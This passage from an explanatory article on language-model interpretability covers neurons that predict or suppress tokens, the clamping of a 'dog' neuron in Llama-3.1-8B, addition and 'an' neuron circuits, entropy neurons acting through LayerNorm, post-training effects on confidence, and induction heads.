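In five copies of GPT-2-medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network. In the last layers, suppression neurons abruptly became more common than prediction neurons. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern.

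Suppression neurons were also far more active when the next word belonged to the set they suppress. A neuron that makes years less likely tended to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons of both kinds target the same tokens. The researchers propose that these neurons make partly independent errors, and that the model combines them into a more robust and better calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next. This explanation fits the activations, but they did not test it by removing neurons. They also found a few neurons that change the model's confidence while barely favouring any token.

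### The "dog" neuron

Recent models complicate the picture because their neurons have two input vectors. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, the activation is a product:

$$n_u = \operatorname{SiLU}\big(x \cdot w_u^{\text{gate}}\big) \times \big(x \cdot w_u^{\text{up}}\big)$$

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, and the second can make the activation positive or negative. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed, which lowers the scores of tokens it would otherwise raise.

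In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) multiplied the "up" vectors of all 458,752 neurons in this model by the unembedding to score each neuron against every token. This took under ten seconds on one graphics card. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 had an unusually high score for "dog" and also scored highly for "puppy" and for words for dog in other languages. A neuron in the last layer had unusually high scores for "California", "Sacramento" and "LA".

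Because these are input vectors, the readout indicates what a neuron detects, not what it writes. To test the effect on the output, Davies clamped each neuron, holding its activation at a chosen value regardless of the text. After "My favourite animal is", large negative values for the dog neuron reduced the probability of "dog" to zero, and large positive values raised it above 0.9. The California neuron had the opposite effect, with strongly negative values making "California" almost certain after "I live in". Its input vector had correctly indicated the topic but not the direction of the effect.

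Davies also clamped the dog neuron at 145 in the chat version of the model and asked the model for its favourite animal. The clamped model always talked about dogs, whereas the unmodified model also named elephants, cats and sloths. Davies describes 145 as arbitrarily high. The experiment is good evidence that the neuron can make the model write "dog", but it doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes when the model writes "dog" normally.

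The search was less successful for rarer topics. Looking for "Dumbledore" led to a neuron for "wizard", and clamping it made the model talk about wizards in general.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

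The leading explanation for why a single neuron responds to many concepts has been superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If most concepts are absent from any given text, a network can assign each concept its own direction with only a little interference. The network can then represent more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron responds to every concept whose direction overlaps with its input vector.

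If this is right, neurons are the wrong units to study. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* helped popularise an alternative, which is to train a second network to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$ and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

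Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most features at zero. The match is never perfect, so any explanation built from the features leaves out part of what the model computed. Each layer of each model also needs its own autoencoder.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, which is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors. The individual dimensions of that sum, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves.

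Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. They then measured how much of the logit gap $m$ between the two verbs survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

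A score of 1 means the kept neurons reproduce the model's whole preference. In the reverse test, the researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else, and the ideal score is 0.

Circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from block outputs, but at first they needed somewhat more units than circuits built from autoencoder features. The researchers then switched to an attribution method called relevance patching, which freezes the model's non-linear steps at their values on the current text before it computes gradients. With this method, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, and the neuron circuits no longer needed more units than the autoencoder circuits.

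They also traced the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They found 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

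The comparison with autoencoders is convincing for subject-verb agreement, where only two verb forms compete. It doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Others have challenged superposition itself. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most apparently unrelated responses in a neuron come from generalising across related patterns. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, make a related point about outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the apostle credited with the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since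 the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This reply to the objection is important because what a neuron adds matters more for the choice of a token than the variety of texts that activate it. But the reply does not reduce the number of neurons that an explanation has to cover. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest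 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it had far more in total.

### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Arithmetic is one of the clearest cases in which a small group of neurons has an identifiable function. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not step six places around a circle of months, although earlier work had found that models represent the months in a circle.

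The best evidence for this comes from patching. The researchers found a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the result. When they copied that part of the state from the August question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, possibly because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. Across the month questions, the patched model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though both sums correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

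Most of the addition happens in the feed-forward block of layer 18. The researchers looked there for neurons whose output vectors lie largely within the directions that carry the result, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

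The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group represents the sum as an angle, like the hand of a clock with as many marks as the group's period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the hand of the ten-mark clock points to 2. The neurons in a group determine the angle jointly. Their output vectors, each scaled by the neuron's activation, add up to a vector that points in that direction.

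A simplified score makes it clear why several clocks are useful. Suppose that each clock adds $\cos(2\pi(n-22)/T)$ to the score of a candidate answer $n$, where $T$ is the period:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
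| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The number 42 ties with 22 here, and only the clocks with periods of 50 and 100 can separate them. Removing the clock with period 2 shrinks 22's lead over 23 from 2.93 to 0.93 but leaves its lead over 24 unchanged. Similarly, when the researchers ablated the two neurons with period 2 in the real model, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity to the right answer.

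The account covers only one model and one step, the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, which is often where the model fails. Patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of the cases where the model wrongly answered questions like "twenty months after October".

### Searching for neuron groups without choosing a task

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identified groups of neurons from ordinary text, rather than starting with a task chosen by people as Arora and Feucht each did. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half of them educational web pages and the rest split between Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million more chosen for particular behaviours.

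For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last position by the size of its gradient attribution to the top token's log probability, then kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. As a check, they scored neurons the same way on addition prompts. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of Feucht's 28 neurons.

The researchers then built a graph with neurons as points. Two neurons that often score highly will sometimes appear together by chance, so the researchers linked a pair only if it appeared together much more often than chance predicts. Suppose each of two neurons makes the list for 1% of ten million prompts. By chance they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 30. The threshold was eight standard deviations above chance, so they would need to share roughly 1,250 prompts to be linked.

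The researchers then used Leiden, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the graph into groups of strongly linked neurons. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pooled the groups, which they call communities. They kept those with up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the highest-scoring neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts.

Finally, they tested the communities on new prompts. In each test, they zeroed some neurons in a set of layers that the community spans and measured the KL divergence from the original next-token distribution. A community had to pass all three tests on the same prompt and layers. The last column shows the median results for one community, which affects the word after "an".

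| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence | Result for "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

The layer test is meant to prevent trivial successes. If a layer's neurons barely affect a prediction, deleting nearly all of them does no harm, so any community would look sufficient.

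### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The "an" community has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. They make words that begin with a vowel more likely. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, the top prediction was "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an".

Shilov and colleagues measured the effects in the table on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose without checking whether the community mattered for them. The original top token had an average probability of 0.57, and zeroing the six neurons changed it by 0.42 on average. Zeroing six random neurons barely changed it. When they kept the six neurons and four always-on neurons but zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the top token's probability changed by only 0.08. For a few prompts, the prediction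 didn't depend on the community. For example, the phrase "to give you an" itself makes "example" likely.

Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly every neuron in the same layers, possibly because the remaining neurons make the prediction worse when the six are missing. The six also can't fully explain why the model chose "essential". They only have to make words that begin with a vowel likely, and later layers, which all ran normally in these tests, can still select among "essential", "important" and "active".

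To find out how the six neurons work together, the researchers tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts. They zeroed the other neurons in those layers, except for the always-on ones.

| Members of the community kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.06–0.07 |
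| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing any one of the six neurons from the full group makes almost no difference. The neurons push in the same direction with unequal strength, and several different subsets are enough to produce the effect, a pattern Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting. Ablating the neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of the six matters.

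Some communities lack this kind of backup. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of its neurons raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much text the communities cover

The search found thousands of communities. At least one of them passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts, and Shilov and colleagues count these prompts as explained. "Explained" here means only that in at least one layer, a community and the always-on neurons can stand in for all the layer's neurons without changing the prediction much. The other layers and all the attention heads run as usual, and they may account for most of the prediction.

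The share falls to 8.7% if one community has to do this in at least four of the model's 32 layers at once, and to 3.3% if it has to do so in at least twelve.

Some passes happen by chance, because many communities are each tested on many combinations of layers. The researchers estimated how many by shuffling neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a separate run with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, while the real ones covered 9.9%. This baseline applies to the one-layer standard, and there is no equivalent for twelve layers.

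A language model sorted the communities from one of the six settings by function, though Shilov and colleagues warn that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Communities for common phrases such as "each other" made up 42.3% of the total. Another 19.5% suppressed particular tokens and were concentrated in the last layers, like the suppression neurons in GPT-2. In one example, removing two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fraction" from 0.21 to 0.74 in a context where the word made little sense. Communities for grammar made up only 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that all the communities covered. Those for retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, accounted for 2.9% of those prompts.

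The other nine tenths of prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons, or on small ones that the search missed. The search scored and ablated neurons only at the last position, so it could not find neurons at an earlier word that prepare information for later use, which attention heads would have to carry forward. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the group that repeats "Delta.exe" works with heads that copy from earlier text, but they have not tested this.

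## How does a model set its confidence in the next token?

Most of the neurons described so far raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 models that instead change the model's confidence, and named them entropy neurons.

A model's confidence affects its training loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next. High confidence lowers the loss a little when the model is right and raises it a lot when it is wrong. A model that minimizes its average loss is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 come next about 70% of the time.

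### Lowering every logit at once

Entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors, yet they barely change the logits directly. Training penalises large weights, so a long vector that had no effect should have shrunk, which means these neurons probably do something else. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what that is.

They first scored each neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small by how unevenly its output vector $w$ affects the vocabulary:

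$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \operatorname{Var}_v\!\left(\frac{w\cdot u_v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert u_v\rVert}\right)$$

Only the gaps between logits affect the next-token probabilities, so a neuron with a very low score has little direct effect on them. The researchers picked six neurons with low scores and long output vectors.

Stolfo and colleagues then looked at where those vectors point. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding splits the residual stream into 768 directions at right angles to one another. Each direction has a singular value, which is how far the logits move in response to a step of length 1 in that direction. The values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, so a neuron can write in the last dozen or so directions without directly changing the logits much. They call these directions the effective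 null space of the unembedding, and all six neurons write almost entirely into it.

Writing there still makes the residual stream longer, and the final LayerNorm divides the stream by its standard deviation. Suppose the rest of the stream is a vector $r$ with a mean of zero, and the neuron adds $n w$ at right angles to it. Leaving out LayerNorm's learned shift, which the division doesn't affect, each logit becomes

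$$z_v' = z_v \cdot \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + n^2\lVert w\rVert^2}}$$

The factor is the same for every token. If $n w$ is about 1.73 times as long as $r$, the standard deviation doubles and every logit halves. In the tea example, the logits go from 3, 2 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0:

| | cup | mug | hat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.714 |
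| Halved logits | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 0.953 |

Halving the logits has the same effect as a temperature of 2, except that the amount of scaling can vary from one position to the next. A single neuron has a smaller effect. If $n w$ were a third as long as $r$, the logits would fall by only about 5%. The same mechanism can also raise confidence. If the stream already has a component in the null space and the neuron writes in the opposite direction, the two partly cancel, the standard deviation shrinks and the logits grow.

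### Testing the route through LayerNorm

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues measured each neuron's total and direct effects on the loss. They measured the total effect by applying mean ablation to the neuron and recording how much the loss changed, up or down. They measured the direct effect the same way, but kept LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. If a neuron works by changing the divisor, its direct effect should be much smaller than its total effect.

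On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was clearly smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of it.

The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Microsoft's Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which also divides by the size of the stream. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the top token. The LayerNorm route accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. It accounted for only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so their entropy neurons must also work in some other way.

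It is less clear why a model would leave a dozen directions almost unused. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero and so encourages redundancy. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. This supports a link between dropout and the null space, but dropout's link to entropy neurons is an inference.

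Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it treats the LayerNorm divisor as a constant. An entropy neuron that halved the logits in the tea example would score about zero for the gap between "cup" and "mug", even though it cut that gap from 1 to 0.5.

The same assumption distorts the scores of ordinary components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the attribution score of each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted that head's output before the final LayerNorm. The scores' average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect.

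### Falling back on word frequency

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction closer to how common each token is in general. Without any context, the best probability to give "the" is its frequency in ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues looked for this behavior in Pythia 410M because its training data is public, so they could count the tokens. When the model's distribution had higher entropy, it tended to be closer to the token frequencies, as measured by KL divergence.

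They then looked for neurons that produce this shift, which they named token frequency neurons. Let $f_v$ be the frequency of token $v$. A neuron that adds $a \ln f_v$ to each logit changes the token's weight in the softmax to

$$e^{z_v + a\ln f_v} = e^{z_v} f_v^{\,a}$$

With $a = 0.5$, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of 10. A negative $a$ favors the rarer token. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons act on the logits directly and can change the ranking of tokens.

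To identify token frequency neurons, the researchers ablated each neuron in the last layer, then restored the part of the logits that lies along the frequency direction. If this undid much of the ablation's effect, the neuron had been acting through token frequency. Several neurons in Pythia 410M passed this test, and they also found some in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect than token frequency neurons on how far the model's predictions were from the plain token frequencies.

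The example they studied most closely is neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M (neuron 417 in layer 23, the last layer, counting from zero). When it is more active, the model's distribution moves towards the plain token frequencies. It suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a neuron with this effect.

Stolfo and colleagues' explanation is that the model's predictions favour common tokens even more than the frequencies justify. Suppose that "cup", "mug" and "hat" have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, which is too much for "cup". Setting $a = -0.5$ lowers the probability of "cup" to about 0.644 and raises the other two to about 0.306 and 0.051. The KL divergence of the plain frequencies from the model's distribution falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

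### Hedging when text repeats

Lowering confidence helps when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378, was highly active after the token "Mes" in one web text. The model strongly expected "otherapy", as in "mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. Stolfo and colleagues capped this neuron's activation at its average. Across many tokens, the cap slightly lowered the loss where the model was right and raised it where the model was confidently wrong.

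In the tea example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.35 to 0.60 if the next word is "cup", but lowers it from 3.35 to 2.10 if the next word is "hat". If those were the only two outcomes, halving the logits would lower the average loss whenever "hat" came up more than about 17% of the time.

Repeated text is useful for studying how a model limits its confidence, because the model becomes very confident once it can copy. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens. The model's loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second copy, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Clipping neuron 11.2378 to its average from the first copy reduced the entropy in the second copy by up to a further 70%, so this neuron normally makes the model much less confident that the repetition will continue. Clipping two of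 the others, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy, so not every entropy neuron lowers confidence.

The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 web passages that repeated a six-token phrase, clipping 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, was strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Copying is riskiest there because a second "Mr." may be followed by a name other than "Smith".

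Neuron 11.2378 depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The researchers disabled these heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling one head in layer 5 lowered the neuron's activity considerably. Disabling two more heads as well brought the activity close to its level in the first copy, although disabling either of those two alone had little effect. The heads that make the model confident therefore also activate a neuron that limits that confidence.

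If entropy neurons restrain copying, removing them should make a model copy more. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model answers "Italy" if it copies from the prompt and "France" if it relies on its training. Mean ablation of the entropy neurons changed the type of answer in 0.1% to 1% of prompts, depending on the model. Among prompts where Llama-3-8B had originally given neither the copied nor the learned answer, ablation switched 6.2% to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% for ablating random neurons. In Mistral-7B, ablating the entropy neurons switched none of these prompts to the copied answer.

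These effects are small, and the experiment was unlikely to find large ones because the models always chose the most likely token. Dividing all the logits by the same number almost never changes which token that is, so the few changed answers must come mainly from what these neurons write outside the null space. Those answers provide little evidence about how the neurons affect the probability of copying when the top token stays the same.

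### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

A more drastic test removes LayerNorm altogether. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing them all at once ruined the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little further after each change. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss on a filtered test set was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version that still had LayerNorm.

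The entropy neurons kept their long output vectors after LayerNorm was removed, but ablating them no longer affected entropy or loss. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three lowered the entropy by more than 3% while changing the loss by only about 0.1%. Since the neurons' weights still had the same form without LayerNorm, this is strong evidence that they depend on its division.

The modified models were also less well calibrated. Baroni and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if the top token has a probability of about 0.8 at 1,000 positions and is right at 750 of them, the gap for that group is 0.05. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53 and raised the calibration error from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error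 as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

For the largest model, GPT-2 XL, the paper also gives figures for a control that had the same amount of further training but kept LayerNorm:

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Further training, LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

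Removing LayerNorm did only slight damage in GPT-2 XL. Entropy was higher without LayerNorm than in the control, so the further training alone accounts for the drop from the original. The calibration error rose by only 0.003. These figures give weak support for Baroni and colleagues' description of all their modified models, including GPT-2 XL, as significantly overconfident. They also report that ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original XL moved its confidence in the opposite direction from that seen in the smaller models.

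Disabling entropy neurons doesn't explain all of the overconfidence either. In the control version of GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three entropy neurons made its entropy match that of the version without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network may also estimate uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

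LayerNorm also limits confidence without needing special neurons. It fixes the length of the final vector, which limits how large any logit can get. The modified GPT-2 XL had no such limit, and its average loss on one unfiltered test set was 130. Three texts out of 10,000 caused this. They contained characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the data used for the further training, and the loss on individual tokens went above a million.

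### What post-training changes

All these experiments used models trained only to predict text, whereas chatbots and reasoning models also go through post-training. In post-training, a model may learn to imitate example answers and may be rewarded for good outputs (reinforcement learning). Earlier research had found that post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with the base models they start from. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether entropy neurons could be the reason.

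Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and picked the ten clearest entropy neurons in each version. For each model, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both versions, and their weights were almost unchanged. They concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence after post-training.

Du and colleagues' evidence does not fully support that claim, because they compared only weights and did not ablate any neurons. A neuron with the same output vector can still be more or less active after post-training, because the layers before it have changed. They also selected neurons from the quarter with the longest output vectors. Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of these models, the neurons that write mostly into the null space have relatively short output vectors. The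 comparison may therefore have missed some of the neurons that matter in the Llama-3.1 models.

Confidence depends heavily on the kind of post-training. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and another received rewards for correct final answers. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and training moves its next-token distribution towards the larger model's at every step.

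They measured confidence at each token as the average of $-\ln p$ over the $k$ most likely tokens. This average is higher when the distribution is more peaked, because the tokens after the first then have very low probabilities. In the tea example with $k = 3$, the average is 1.68, compared with 1.10 if all three tokens were equally likely.

The first column of results below uses confidence scores taken before the model has written anything. It gives the chance that a problem the model goes on to solve scored higher than one it fails, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns give accuracy when the model answers each problem many times and the most common answer is used, first counting all attempts and then only the most confident tenth. All figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

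| Version | Confidence before writing | All attempts vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to start out more confident on problems it would fail, but its confidence over a whole solution was a good indicator of whether the answer was right. After on-policy distillation, early confidence was a useful indicator instead, but later in the solutions the model became more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. The experiment covers only one base model and only mathematics. It tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether it is calibrated. A model could rank its answers perfectly and still give a probability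 of 0.99 to answers that are right 80% of the time.

The size of the shift also varies. In *Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025), reinforcement learning lowered the average entropy in a model's reasoning only from 0.431 to 0.405. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that directly rewards low entropy, and scores on mathematics and science tests still rose even though the training used no information about which answers were correct.

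Training data also affects a model's confidence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) scored from 0 to 1 how confident models were in their answers to questions about values. With supervised fine-tuning, the score was close to 1 at either end of a range of data mixtures and below 0.25 for a balanced mixture. With another training method, it stayed above 0.85 across the whole range.

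None of these post-training studies connects a measured change in confidence to particular neurons. The experiments that ablated entropy neurons used non-reasoning models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the much larger reasoning models in use today depend on such neurons. Researchers could test this in open models by running a base model and its reasoning-trained version on the same text, comparing the final LayerNorm's divisor at each token, and then ablating the neurons that write into the null space in both.

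## What do attention heads contribute to the choice of a token?

A neuron has access only to the residual stream at its own position, so attention heads must bring in any information from earlier tokens. A head can affect the choice of a token directly, by changing the token's score, or indirectly, by supplying information that later heads and neurons use.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

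With LayerNorm left out, a head's direct effect on the logit of token $v$ is a sum over positions:

$$\Delta z_v = \sum_{j \le i} \underbrace{\alpha_{ij}}_{\text{where the head attends}} \times \underbrace{\big(x_j W_V W_O \cdot u_v\big)}_{\text{what it writes from there}}$$

To set the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, the head computes a query, $x_i W_Q$, at the current position and a key, $x_j W_K$, at each position it could attend to. The larger the dot product of the query and a position's key, the more weight that position gets. In the tea example, the 1.6 that head A added to the logit of "cup" could be a weight of 0.8 on "tea" multiplied by a score of 2.0.

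A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the head must attend to something. When no earlier token matches the query, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text and copy very little from it.

In a model with one layer of attention and no neurons, $x_j$ is just the embedding of a token. Elhage and colleagues could therefore describe each head with two tables that cover every pair of tokens:

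$$W_E W_Q W_K^{\top} W_E^{\top} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

The left-hand table gives the attention score for each pair of tokens, and the right-hand table gives the effect on every logit of attending to each token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied: attending to a token raised that token's logit.

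This split between attending and writing also causes a particular kind of error. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and raises the probability that "mind" or "bay" comes next. This helps the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head writes depends only on "keep", so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this.

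In deeper models, $x_i$ and $x_j$ also contain what earlier layers have added, so an earlier head can change what a later head copies, or change where it attends by altering its queries or keys.

### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood case of heads working together is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose each word is one token, and a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again.

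1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends one position back and adds the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information, so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The head copies "Dursley", which raises its logit.

This takes two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer but not one-layer models. GPT-2 also seems to use another method, in which an earlier head finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position, which the induction head then moves forward by one.

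The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it works even on random ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads are the main reason why models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which it calls in-context learning. The paper measures this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period.

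To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key was a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

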